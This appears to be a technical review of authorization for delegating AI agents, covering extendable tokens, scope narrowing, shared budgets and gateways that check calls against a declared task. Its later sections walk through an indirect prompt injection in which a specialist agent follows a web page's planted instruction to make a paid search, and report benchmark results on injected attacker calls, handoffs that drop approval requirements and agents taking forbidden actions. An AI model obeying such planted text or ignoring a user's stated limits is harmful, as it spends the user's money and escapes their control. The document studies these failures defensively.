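| Delegating more often than the token allows | Rejected | Accepted |
| Delegating without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |

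The 600 trials repeat six attacks 100 times each. Software that checks a signature or an expiry time should give the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little to what six trials would show. The test can help find programming errors, but it cannot show how the protocol would fare against a different attack.

The two cases that set AIP apart test rules specific to AIP. A plain JWT could not have rejected those attempts because it has no limit on delegations and no field for a reason. The rule requiring a reason is also weak, because "x" would satisfy it as well as "Research climate policy trends" does.

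AIP's advantage might have been smaller against a full OAuth system. An authorization server can refuse to extend a chain beyond a set length, as the *OAuth Actor Profile* draft requires. OAuth could also have rejected some attacks that Prakash did not try, such as a dishonest service reusing a token it had received. None of the six attacks put a false delegator's name in a block.

A test that counts only rejected attacks also cannot show whether a system wrongly rejects valid chains. In a separate test, Prakash tried 100 times to widen a token's authority, including by raising its budget, and both implementations rejected every attempt. But the August revision replaced the original budget rule because that rule could either reject valid chains or let every chain pass, depending on how the tool supplied the data.

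### When to use extendable tokens

| | Server-signed "delegation_chain" | AIP | HDP 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to delegate | The authorization server | Only the current token | The issuer or its private key |
| Who could invent a hop | The server, unless the agents sign too | Anyone who holds the token | Anyone with the issuer's key |
| Limits at each hop | Optional | Yes | No |
| Can the last agent remove its own hop? | No | Only if it kept or received the earlier token | Yes |

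An extendable token is a good choice when agents delegate often and in ways nobody can plan. The specialist might create twenty temporary agents, each with access to one source for five minutes. With AIP it can write the twenty blocks itself, whereas token exchange would require at least twenty requests to an authorization server. The tool can also verify tokens from another company without an arrangement between the two companies' authorization servers, as long as the tool's owner accepts that company as an issuer.

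Server-signed records are better when somebody has to supervise the delegations. The server can ask Alice before the orchestrator brings in an unfamiliar agent, or refuse an agent that her employer has banned. It also has a record of every delegation it approved, even if the agent never used the resulting token. With AIP, the orchestrator could give a token to any number of agents, and Alice's company would learn only about those that called tools that shared their logs. Stopping a task early is also easier when agents have to return to a server.

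Confidentiality is another reason to prefer a server. An agent cannot remove earlier blocks from an AIP token, so the token shows the search tool every agent in the chain and the reason for each delegation. If Alice's company were preparing an acquisition, a reason such as "check the target's debts" could reveal it. The server-signed profiles that Prasad and colleagues propose can hide earlier agents from the tool.

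OAuth also fits existing systems better. A tool that already accepts OAuth tokens would need a Biscuit library or the proxy, a list of trusted issuers and a way to find their keys. AIP is still an individual draft, due to expire on 20 February 2027. Many organizations would first have to give their agents separate identities. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

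The two approaches can also work together. Prakash suggests that a token from an OAuth exchange could be the basis for the authority block. Alice's authorization server could approve the task and the move to the research company, and the specialist could then extend the token for its own temporary agents. The server would still control whether the outside company receives Alice's authority, but the specialist could create a translator without the server's approval. If the tool's owner needs to prove later which agent delegated to which, the agents should also sign their blocks with their own keys.

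## Checking that authority narrowed at each hop

Suppose the search tool has verified every signature in the chain from Alice through the orchestrator to the specialist, and no agent is missing. The specialist could still have more authority than the orchestrator gave it. For example, the orchestrator might pass on only permission to search, but an authorization server might then give the specialist a token that also permits deleting saved searches. The list of agents would be the same as if the token permitted only searching.

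Attenuation means that the receiver can do no more than the giver. If an agent's authority is the set of calls it may make, each agent's set must be a subset of the one before:

```
specialist's calls ⊆ orchestrator's calls ⊆ calls Alice approved
```

An agent may pass on all the authority it has, but it may not add any. To check this, the tool needs to know the limits at every hop, or it has to trust another party that has compared them.

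### A scope with four parts

Muruaga's model, the Agentic Principal Chain, describes an agent's authority as a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of actions that must not both occur in the same session. Two scopes combine like this:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
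```

The result permits only what both scopes permit and prohibits whatever either one prohibits. At each hop, software outside the language model combines the giver's scope with the scope of the receiver's role. Suppose Alice's orchestrator can also read company files, and the research company normally lets its specialist download articles from a news archive:

| Part | Orchestrator | Specialist's role | Specialist in Alice's task |
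|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Search tool, mail tool, company files | Search tool, news archive | Search tool |
| Actions | Search, send mail, read files | Search, download | Search |
| Data | Public, internal | Public | Public |
| Prohibited pairs | Read files + search | Download + publish | Both pairs |

The specialist loses access to the archive because the orchestrator never had it, and it doesn't get access to mail because its role doesn't include mail. Alice's company prohibits reading files and then searching because a search query could reveal what was in the files.

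Muruaga notes that a prohibited pair has no effect once the agent has lost one of the two actions. This holds only for the specialist's own actions, because the model keeps one history for the whole session. If the orchestrator had read a company file before delegating, the first prohibition would still block the specialist's search.

Scopes combine to the same result in any order, and repeating a scope changes nothing. A later agent therefore cannot recover a permission or remove a prohibition by adding another hop.

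However, the formula narrows authority by role, not by task. If the specialist's role included sending mail, it would receive that permission even if the orchestrator wanted it only to search. To narrow by task, the formula would have to include the orchestrator's request as a third scope, which the combination rule could easily handle.

Intersection also silently drops excess permissions. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that create other agents. The runtime looks up the parent's grant in a ledger and refuses any request that exceeds it, rather than trimming the request to fit. A specialist agent that needs mail access its parent lacks would then fail at the start instead of halfway through its work.

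In *L3M*, an agent can also receive a grant from its grandparent after it has started, so it may legitimately hold authority its parent lacks. The overall limit on authority is the first agent's grant plus certain resources that belong to the agents in between. In a system like this, a tool that compared each agent only with its parent would reject some valid grants, so it needs to check who issued each one.

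### Why the reachable damage cannot grow

Muruaga also limits how much damage an agent can do. Each resource gets a "blast radius" score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard a change is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and sending external email 0.78. Every agent has a ceiling, and the system keeps a total of what the chain has already used. The agent can reach a resource only if its scope includes the resource and the score fits within what remains:

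```
reach(p) = { r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p) }
```

Muruaga's theorem is that this set never grows from one agent to the next:

```
reach(specialist) ⊆ reach(orchestrator)
```

Because of the intersection, the specialist's resources are a subset of the orchestrator's. The specialist's ceiling is no higher and its used total is no lower, so it has no more allowance left than the orchestrator. Any resource that fits within the specialist's remaining allowance therefore also fits within the orchestrator's. The same argument applies at every later hop.

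The theorem depends on the specialist inheriting the orchestrator's used total. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each hop, so the specialist's ceiling is 0.7. If it inherits the 0.7 already used, it has nothing left. If its count started at zero, it would have 0.7 left and could change a shared document, which uses 0.40 and is more than the orchestrator has left. An orchestrator that had used up its allowance could then get more by delegating.

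If an attacker takes over the specialist, the theorem limits the damage to the specialist's scope and remaining allowance. This could still be a lot, because the reachable set doesn't have to shrink at any point in the chain. The theorem also assumes the scores are correct, so if someone scored a resource too low, too many agents would have access to it.

Muruaga tested the implementation on 99 delegation chains of two to eight hops, covering 20 categories of attack. It correctly allowed the 23 valid calls and refused the other 76. Including valid calls matters because a system that refused everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The results are good evidence that the code follows the model, but they don't show that real organizations would assign sensible roles and scores. Narrowing the scope and signing the result took a median of 0.015 milliseconds per hop on a laptop, so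 the step adds very little delay.

### Eight specialists and one budget

Unlike permission to search, a spending limit can be exceeded even when every token passes the check. Suppose the orchestrator divides the research among eight specialists and gives each one an AIP token with a ceiling of 100 cents. The search tool confirms that each token's ceiling is no more than the 500 cents Alice approved, so all eight tokens pass. If each specialist spends its full 100 cents, the total is 800.

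No agent exceeded its ceiling, and authority didn't widen at any hop. The orchestrator can let eight agents search without creating a new kind of access, but letting eight agents spend 100 cents each allows 800 cents of spending in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats narrowing a scope and conserving a budget as separate problems. Muruaga's theorem doesn't rule out the overspending, because it compares each specialist only with the orchestrator, and all eight comparisons hold. To prevent overspending, all eight specialists must draw on a single total.

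Spending could exceed even 800 cents if a specialist goes over its own ceiling. A token does not change when an agent uses it, so one specialist could run ten searches at 60 cents each, with every search under the 100-cent ceiling. Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the software that runs the agents.

#### Making the ceilings add up

One remedy is to require that an agent's own costs and the budgets it hands out fit within its budget:

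```
own cost + sum of children's budgets ≤ own budget
```

The orchestrator's 500 cents must cover every budget it hands out, so it could give eight specialists 60 cents each and keep 20 for itself. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies this rule to a whole plan of agents before any model runs, so it can reject a plan that exceeds the budget without spending anything. But this requires knowing all the specialists in advance. The search tool can't make this check from one specialist's token, because the token contains nothing about the other seven.

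Fixed shares also waste money. If one specialist needs only 10 of its 60 cents, the other 50 go unused, while another specialist may have to stop early.

#### Keeping a running total

The alternative is a shared balance. Before each search, the service that keeps the balance sets aside the most the search could cost, and refuses the search if too little remains. Once the actual price is known, it returns the difference. If eight specialists each try to reserve 100 cents, the first five succeed and the other three have to wait or stop.

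The service must check the balance and subtract from it in one step. Otherwise two specialists can both read that 100 cents remain and both spend them. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports, and 11 of them involved this kind of race between parallel agents. Khan searched for overruns, so the catalogue cannot show how common they are. In an experiment, a counter with the race overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did.

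Reserving the money before a call also matters. *Agent Contracts* (2026), another scheme for dividing budgets, reports that its agents kept to the rules in every delegation tested. But Zhu and Wang point out that its monitor checks spending between actions, so a single expensive call can exceed the limit before anyone knows its price. The drawback of reserving the maximum price is that it may be far above the final price. For calls to language models, Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost.

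A lost message can cause the same money to be spent twice. Suppose a specialist buys a report for 100 cents and the reply never arrives. The orchestrator assumes the purchase failed and gives the 100 cents to another specialist, which spends them. Then the first purchase goes through after all.

A longer timeout would not solve this, since a delayed reply looks the same as a failed purchase. Zhu and Wang's method keeps the money reserved until the service that handles the purchase either confirms the charge or proves that it can no longer happen. If the service can do neither, the money stays reserved permanently. Alice may lose the use of part of her budget, but her agents cannot exceed it. This guarantee holds only if each purchase has an enforceable maximum price and the agents have no other way to buy things.

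#### What an offline token cannot do

Zhu and Wang prove that the independence that extendable tokens offer is incompatible with a shared budget. For example, two tools might lose contact with each other when both have records showing that 100 cents remain. Each then receives a specialist's request for a 100-cent search. If a tool must always answer from its own records, it has to approve, because its records would look the same if the other tool had received no request. Both approve, and the specialists spend 200 cents when only 100 remained.

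Each tool could instead have its own share of the budget, say 50 cents, from which only that tool may approve charges. Or the tools could contact a shared service before each charge and refuse the search if they can't reach it. A better token format would not remove the need to choose between these approaches.

The search tool can still limit spending on searches by itself. All eight AIP tokens begin with the same authority block, signed once for Alice's task, so the tool could add up the charges under that block and stop at 500 cents. This would not limit what the specialists spend at other tools. To limit spending across the whole task, the tools would have to report their charges to one shared balance or each receive a separate share of the budget.

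### Who should do the narrowing

An authorization server, the delegating agent or a gateway in front of the tool can narrow authority. They have different information and fail in different ways:

| | Authorization server | Delegating agent | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for narrowing | The old token, the request and the server's policy | What the task needs | The agents' roles and each call |
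| Main weakness | Another request for every delegation | May pass on too much | Useless if agents can go around it |
| Running total | Only of the budgets it hands out | None that the tool can rely on | Yes, for calls that go through it |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems and extendable tokens for more decentralized ones. This is reasonable advice on who can issue a narrower token, but the orchestrator has the most information about the task. For example, it has the information that the specialist only needs to search public sources for a few minutes, which a server or gateway could not determine from a role.

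The orchestrator uses a language model to decide what to delegate, though, and a web page or an email could influence that decision. A good token format prevents the orchestrator from delegating more authority than it has, but it could still delegate all of it. If an attacker caused it to pass on Alice's permission to send mail, the token would still satisfy the subset rule.

Muruaga therefore has a gateway calculate the narrower scope outside the model. The gateway handles every call, so it can also keep the session's history and running totals. According to Surapani and colleagues, moving a check away from the model and closer to the resource makes it harder to bypass, but leaves it with less information about the task and possibly little about why the call is being made.

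Using both would work better than using either alone. The orchestrator could request a narrow scope for the task, and the gateway could limit that scope to what the specialist's role allows and track spending. If the orchestrator made a mistake, the specialist would still have at most the permissions that both its role and the orchestrator's own scope allow.

This is harder when the specialist and the search tool belong to a separate research company. A gateway at Alice's company handles her orchestrator's calls, but not the specialist's calls to the search tool. The research company's gateway has to apply Alice's limits to those calls, so it must be able to interpret them.

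### Comparing scopes from different services

The subset rule is easy to apply to Alice's tokens because both use the same short list of names, so a program can check that {search} is a subset of {search, email}. But suppose Alice's company calls its permission "web.read" and the research company calls its own "search". Whether "search" fits within "web.read" depends on what the search tool does. It might save every query or charge money, which Alice's company may not regard as reading.

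Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across hops as a main obstacle to enforcing attenuation. Without one, services cannot automatically reject a step that widens the scope.

The problem exists even within one service. Slides on a proposed OAuth extension, presented at a 2021 IETF meeting, give the example of GitHub's scopes "repo" and "repo:status". The first includes the second, but a program that compares the names as plain text would treat them as unrelated and reject a valid narrowing. The slides also say that a simple comparison of sets mostly works in practice. That may be good enough for one service whose developers know the exceptions, but a gateway that handles tokens from many companies would not have that information.

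#### How far structured permissions help

The extension became IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard that replaces a short scope name with a structured description. A permission to make a payment can contain the amount, the currency and the recipient:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status", "cancel"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
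  "creditorName": "Merchant A"
}
```

Alice's limits would fit this format well. A service could define a "paid_search" type with fields for sources, the maximum price per search and an expiry time. A gateway that supported the type could then check that 100 cents is less than 500 and that every source on the specialist's list is also on the orchestrator's.

But the standard leaves the comparison rules to whoever defines the type. In one of its examples, permission to write includes permission to read, and "admin" includes both. Another service may use the same words without following either rule.

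An empty list does not always mean no access. In another example, an application requests access to bank accounts and leaves the list of accounts empty so that the user can choose them during approval. The authorization server then fills in the list with the user's choices. A program that treated the empty list as no access would wrongly conclude that the server had widened the request.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) also criticizes structured requests for making the user confirm every step. A structured request can permit a single transfer of $100 to Bob, but according to the paper, each call then needs its own permission. This is a fair objection to permissions that list exact values, since Alice can't approve searches her agents haven't chosen yet. It doesn't apply when a service defines a permission type that covers a range of calls, such as any search under 20 cents.

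A gateway also has to interpret unfamiliar types. The 2023 standard defines no metadata for describing types, so companies have to agree on their meanings separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for clients to discover this information automatically, which would help agents construct valid requests for tools they have just found. But the gateway has to determine whether one value includes another, and a description that lists "read" and "write" as possible values may not specify this.

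Software can make the comparison when everyone uses the same policy language. Muruaga describes Progent, a system that represents an agent's permissions as rules about tools and their arguments. A solver determines whether a new policy narrows or expands the old one, and an expansion needs explicit approval. Progent applies this to changes in one agent's policy over time. The same method could compare an orchestrator's policy with a specialist's if both companies used the same policy language and tool names.

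Until such a language is common, the search tool's owner can publish a short list of permissions and state which ones include others. The research company can then map the permissions it accepts from Alice's company onto that list and refuse any it cannot map. Somebody has to maintain the mapping for each partner and review it when either side adds a feature, because a permission that once covered only searching may later also cover exporting the results.

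## Checking that the call serves the person's task

At 23:43, two minutes after its first search, the specialist sends the search tool another one:

```
23:43:52  search  "GreenLedger premium outlook"  90 cents  caller: research-specialist, via orchestrator, for alice
```

The chain is genuine, no hop widened the specialist's authority, and the price is below its 100-cent ceiling. But Alice never wanted this search. Her request to the orchestrator included the words "ask me before you pay for premium sources", which the orchestrator left out of its message to the specialist. One of the web pages the specialist then read contained an instruction for AI researchers to consult GreenLedger's premium outlook, which the page's owner sells, and the specialist followed it.

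This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who cannot address a model directly plants an instruction in text the model will read. An agent reads its operator's instructions, the user's request and retrieved web pages as text, and, according to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the agent has no structural way to keep them apart.

Checking signatures cannot reveal the problem, because the specialist has the right key and token whether the idea came from Alice or from the page. Even a signature on the query itself would be valid in both cases. The recorded reason for the delegation, "Research climate policy trends", doesn't help either, since a premium outlook could well be part of that research.

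### How the task changes between agents

Alice's instruction was lost before any attacker was involved, which seems to be common. In 29 of 292 builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but never passed it to the agent writing the code. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers counted details that arrived too late as coding errors.

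A handoff can also weaken an instruction. The orchestrator might have written "the user likes to hear about premium purchases", which mentions the subject but no longer tells the specialist to stop and ask. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their tests, a reviewer finds that a request, such as sharing a document outside the company, lacks a required approval. Another model call writes a handoff, and an executor chooses an action after reading the handoff but not the full policy.

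The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs. The executor never chose a forbidden action when the handoff stated the requirement in full. When the handoff left the next agent to resolve the missing approval, the requirement was no longer binding in 76.7% of runs, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarizing weakened the requirement in 97.2% of runs and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%. The tasks were synthetic, and the executor had instructions not to treat caveats as obstacles, so the rates of forbidden action could be lower elsewhere.

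To restore the lost information, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and stated in each that the action must stop, which approval was missing, who could give it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Prompting the executor to check for authorization, without changing the handoffs, reduced the rate to 1.6%. That check protects one action, but the next agent to read the handoff would still get the weakened version.

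Summarizing from the original also helps. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small simulated worlds, each passing a 300-character note to the next. After eight turns, a chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory had after four. Where the losses were largest, writing each note from the full record instead of from the previous note recovered 70% to 82% of them. Alice stated her rules, so her agents don't have to discover them as Liu's did, but her orchestrator can use the same remedy by sending her exact words along with its summary.

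Agents can stray from the task even without an attacker or a bad summary. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which an agent puts its own subtask ahead of the overall task. In one example, an agent runs three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. Each search is reasonable by itself, so a tool would have no grounds for refusing it.

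### Declaring the task in advance

Software cannot reliably decide whether a search serves Alice's purpose, but it can compare the search with a list she approved beforehand. In Muruaga's model, whoever starts the session declares the task before the agents begin work. For Alice, the declaration might look like this:

```
objective:   "Find out where climate policy is heading and mail me a summary"
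resources:   sources/public/*, mailbox/alice
actions:     search, send_mail
never:       sources/premium/*
pairs:       search -> sources/public/*
             send_mail -> mailbox/alice
```

The objective in the declaration is for people to read. Muruaga's gateway enforces the rest, starting with the "never" line, which overrides every other permission. The gateway would refuse the GreenLedger search no matter how persuasive the web page was. The declaration can only narrow what the agents' scopes already permit, and an agent cannot change it. In strict mode the gateway refuses a call outside the declaration, while its two milder modes let the call through and flag it in the log.

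McGuinness (2026) proposes in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that the authorization server keep the declaration. The agent submits the goal, resources and constraints, the server works out the permissions that the task needs, and Alice approves them. The server stores the approved task as a "mission" and includes the permissions and a reference to the mission in every token it issues for the task. The search tool can then refuse premium sources by reading the token alone. However, the draft expressly excludes checking whether a call serves the mission's purpose beyond matching these permissions and constraints. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft for the AAuth protocol, borrows a similar approach from the military, where a commander sets the objective and limits and the unit chooses the steps.

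A person or a model still has to turn Alice's prose into a list. If the orchestrator's model does it, it may omit the line about premium sources, as it did in its message to the specialist. Alice can catch the omission if she reads the list before approving it. If an agent proposes the list after reading a malicious page, the list could also suit the attacker.

People also revise their requests. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents on conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws instructions, because a withdrawn instruction can still influence an agent's tool calls. Similarly, if Alice decides at 23:40 that she no longer wants the summary, a gateway that checks calls against a fixed declaration will keep permitting the mail until someone updates the declaration. Under McGuinness's draft, adding permissions requires a new approval, which prevents an agent from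 widening its own task but interrupts Alice whenever she forgot to include a permission.

### Prohibiting combinations of calls

Some harm comes only from a combination of calls. An agent with permission to read company files and send mail can send a confidential file to a stranger without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's scopes address this by prohibiting pairs of actions, but an attacker can avoid a prohibited pair by adding a step. For example, an agent could read a confidential file, copy part of it into a shared document and then send the contents in an internal message. The company may need to permit every pair of these actions, so Muruaga's gateway can also prohibit an ordered sequence of three or more actions, even when other calls come in between.

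The search tool could not enforce such rules. If Alice's company prohibits searching after reading a confidential file, the file server records the reading and the search tool records the search, but only the gateway, which handles every call, has both records. The gateway must run outside the agents, because an agent under an attacker's influence could omit the reading from its account. When the specialist belongs to another company, that company's gateway needs the relevant history from the gateway at Alice's company. A copy inside the token would be out of date as soon as the orchestrator read another file.

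Muruaga proves that the pair rules prevent every outcome the company wants to avoid, provided each of those outcomes requires at least one prohibited pair of actions. When an agent requests the later action of a pair, the earlier one is already in the history, so the gateway refuses and the outcome cannot occur. The proof assumes that the list of pairs is complete and does not change during the session. It also assumes that the gateway decides on one call at a time, which avoids the kind of race that can overspend a shared budget.

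Prohibiting pairs of actions can also block legitimate work. A rule against combining web searches with sending mail would block Alice's summary, which requires both. Muruaga lets a declared task override the prohibition if the task explicitly authorizes both actions. But if "send mail" covers all recipients, this also removes the protection against mailing the findings to an attacker. Alice's company could instead treat mail to her and mail to outsiders as different actions, and prohibit only the latter after a web search. Finer categories make the rules more accurate but take more work to write and maintain.

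Actions that only read data may also be harmful in combination. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that infers a relationship from a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, though none of these reveals it alone. A rule about actions prevents this only if the rule's author anticipated the combination.

### Asking a person

For calls with serious consequences, the gateway can ask Alice for approval. Muruaga's gateway gives each call an impact score, based on much the same factors as a resource's blast radius. A call that scores above a threshold needs an approval token containing a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. The token works once, in one session. If Alice approved a message to her own address and an agent then changed the recipient, the hash would no longer match the call.

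Alice needs good information to decide whether to approve a call. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing her the operation, its destination and arguments, the type of data and the sources that influenced the call, and letting her edit or narrow the call. In the GreenLedger case, the most useful detail would be that the suggestion came from a web page. To show this, the software that runs the specialist has to track which text influenced which call. It could then also require approval whenever the specialist tries to send or buy something after reading untrusted text.

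Too many prompts lead people to approve without reading. A 90-cent search would probably fall below any sensible threshold for a prompt, so Alice would have to rely on the check against the declared task to stop it.

| Check | Who must hold the information | What the search tool can judge from one call |
|---|---|---|
| Declared task | The gateway or authorization server that recorded it | Whether the token permits this source and action |
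| Prohibited combinations | A gateway that handles every call in the session | Nothing about calls to other tools |
| Human approval | The approval service | Whether the approval matches this call, but not whether someone has used it elsewhere |

### Testing the gateway against a compromised model

Ordinary prompt injection tests measure two things together, whether the model obeys the attacker and whether anything stops it when it does. Muruaga isolated the second by assuming the model had already obeyed. In tests built on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the test software waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call. The result therefore depended mainly on the gateway rather than the model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

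This method applies to 609 combinations of a task and an attack. Muruaga's total of 3,154 test cases also includes other kinds of test:

| Test set | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with the attacker's call inserted | 609 | Does the gateway stop a compromised model? |
| AgentDojo without insertion | 949 | How many user tasks still succeed? |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Does the gateway refuse an attacker's call that follows a legitimate one? |
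| Agent Security Bench | 400 | The same, for other tools |
| Delegation chains | 99 | Does authority narrow correctly? |
| Attacks written for this gateway | 43 | Can someone who knows the rules get around them? |

The gateway stopped data theft much more reliably than other harm:

| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and similar transfers, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
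| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Harm by a single call, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

Data theft usually takes two calls, one to read something and one to send it out, so a rule that prohibits this pair of calls can block it. When an attack needs only one call, such as deleting a file, the gateway has to rely on the declared task, which doesn't help if the task needs the same kind of call. This overlap explains 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, including 12 that created calendar events. In the other four, an agent was able to delete a file because no rule prohibited deleting after reading.

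The result for data theft also depends on the list being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent rules, the rate of successful data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

The protection made the agent less useful. Across the 949 runs without insertion, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate on user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. With approvals, success fell from 96.2% to 86.7% on office tasks and from 68.8% to 58.8% on banking tasks, while travel tasks were unaffected. The simulation granted approval whenever that was all a call lacked, so it left out the delay and mistakes of a real person.

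Inserting the attacker's call is a good way to test a gateway, but it doesn't measure how often attackers would persuade a model. The attack also came at the same point every time, but a real attacker could spread it over many calls or adapt after a refusal. Muruaga knew each domain's tools when writing its rules and fixed faulty policies before the final runs, so a company's first set of rules would probably do worse. In the purpose-built tests, the gateway stopped 23 of 24 harmful variants. The remaining one succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

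The AgentDojo tests provide little evidence about delegation because the gateway ran inside one agent's tool loop. Only the 99 chain tests covered several hops. Other designs may perform equally well. In Muruaga's comparison, Progent with handwritten rules also reduced successful attacks to zero and preserved about as much utility in the two domains reported.

### SentinelAgent

A declared task avoids the question of what a piece of text means. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tries to answer it. The system is for government agencies whose agents delegate to one another, and its central service has to approve every delegation. It enforces seven properties:

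| Property | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Authority | No agent passes on more than it received |
| Intent | Each subtask fits the person's original request |
| Policy | The rules attached to the original request apply at every hop |
| Reconstruction | An investigator can trace an action back to the person |
| Containment | After the system detects a violation, it limits further damage |
| Permitted calls | An agent uses only the operations listed for its scope |
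| Permitted outputs | An agent returns only the listed types of output |

Software can check six of these with fixed rules. To check intent, the service first searches the subtask's description for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the original request. Because this model often mistakes a change of topic for a contradiction, the service overrules it when the description contains ordinary words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones. An attacker could exploit this by including "verify" and avoiding the suspicious words.

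#### Is checking intent necessarily uncertain?

Patil argues that no deterministic method can classify the intent of free text without either missing some attacks or rejecting some legitimate requests. Patil supports this partly with Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Patil acknowledges that delegation requests are not programs and offers the theorem only as an analogy. The analogy is weak because a service that permits a short list of operations doesn't have to predict the behaviour of every possible program.

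The other part uses eight ambiguous requests and is more convincing. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. A method that uses only the request's wording must give the same answer for both purposes, so it will be wrong about one of them.

But this argument is about missing information, and it applies equally to a probabilistic method. If the outreach request scored 60% for the charity, it would also score 60% for the data seller. Probabilities can help a service choose which kind of error to risk, but they can't distinguish identical requests. More context, such as the recipient's name or the calls that follow, might distinguish them. Patil also makes an exception for requests written in a formal grammar, and a declared task is close to that.

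Alice's search tool receives a short query, "GreenLedger premium outlook", which a person might send for good reasons. No classifier can determine from the query alone whether Alice or a web page prompted it.

#### What the tests found

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate. No configuration in this table rejected a legitimate request:

| Checks in use | Attacks detected |
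|---|---|
| Intent, with the standard language model | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% |
| Permitted outputs | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The intent check therefore contributed nothing to the perfect score. Patil presents the check as an early filter that can stop some attacks before an agent receives a token.

Training the language model on government examples raised its detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3%. The 88.3% comes from cross-validation on 190 examples, which means repeatedly training the model on some of them and testing it on the rest, so it isn't comparable with the results on the 516 scenarios. The trained model also wrongly flagged 12.3% of legitimate requests before the overruling step. In a separate test with carefully reworded attacks, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 (13%).

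Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each attack category so that at least one check could catch it. Another 45 attacks that used different techniques, such as disguised web addresses, also failed, but they mostly tested whether the software enforced its lists correctly. An automated search of 2.7 million states in a model of the design found no violation of the six fixed-rule properties. This is good evidence that the design is consistent, but the search did not cover intent.

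The GreenLedger search would probably pass the check because it uses a permitted operation, returns ordinary search results and has an innocent description. Patil concedes that an attack with these three features would succeed.

### Authorization or more reliable models

Muruaga argues that the consequences of prompt injection are an authorization problem, because an agent without access to external email cannot send a file to a stranger, whatever it reads. Surapani and colleagues largely agree. They value training models to ignore untrusted instructions, but only as a first filter, because trained models are less likely to follow them but still might. They also point out that training rewards a measurable proxy for what designers want, so a model's own objective doesn't reliably reflect what its user authorized.

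Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Some earlier figures also exaggerated the danger. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* found that counting any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a successful attack gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking the arguments of the same calls gave 1.2%. One small model with a reported rate of 62.8% had refused every injected instruction it read.

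The remaining risk is too high to rely on models alone. *INFUSE* (2026) tested several families of models without added defences. On average, an AI judge rated 19.6% of attacks successful, and an automatic check rated 15.4% successful. Muruaga cites a Gray Swan competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

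The case for outside authorization is therefore strong for data theft and irreversible actions. Muruaga's evaluation provides the best evidence, because no data theft succeeded even though the test assumed that the model had already failed. But the same evaluation suggests that authorization isn't enough, since 60.4% of the harmful single calls in InjecAgent got through. Tighter rules on the arguments of a call could stop some of them. But when the attacker's call looks just like one the task requires, the outcome depends on whether the model ignores the attacker.

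Alice's company could have prevented the GreenLedger search with one line in a declared task. If the web page had instead sent the specialist to a misleading free article, the search for that article would have matched the declared task, cost almost nothing and needed no approval. Only the specialist's judgement could have kept the article out of Alice's summary.

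## Withdrawing authority while a task is running

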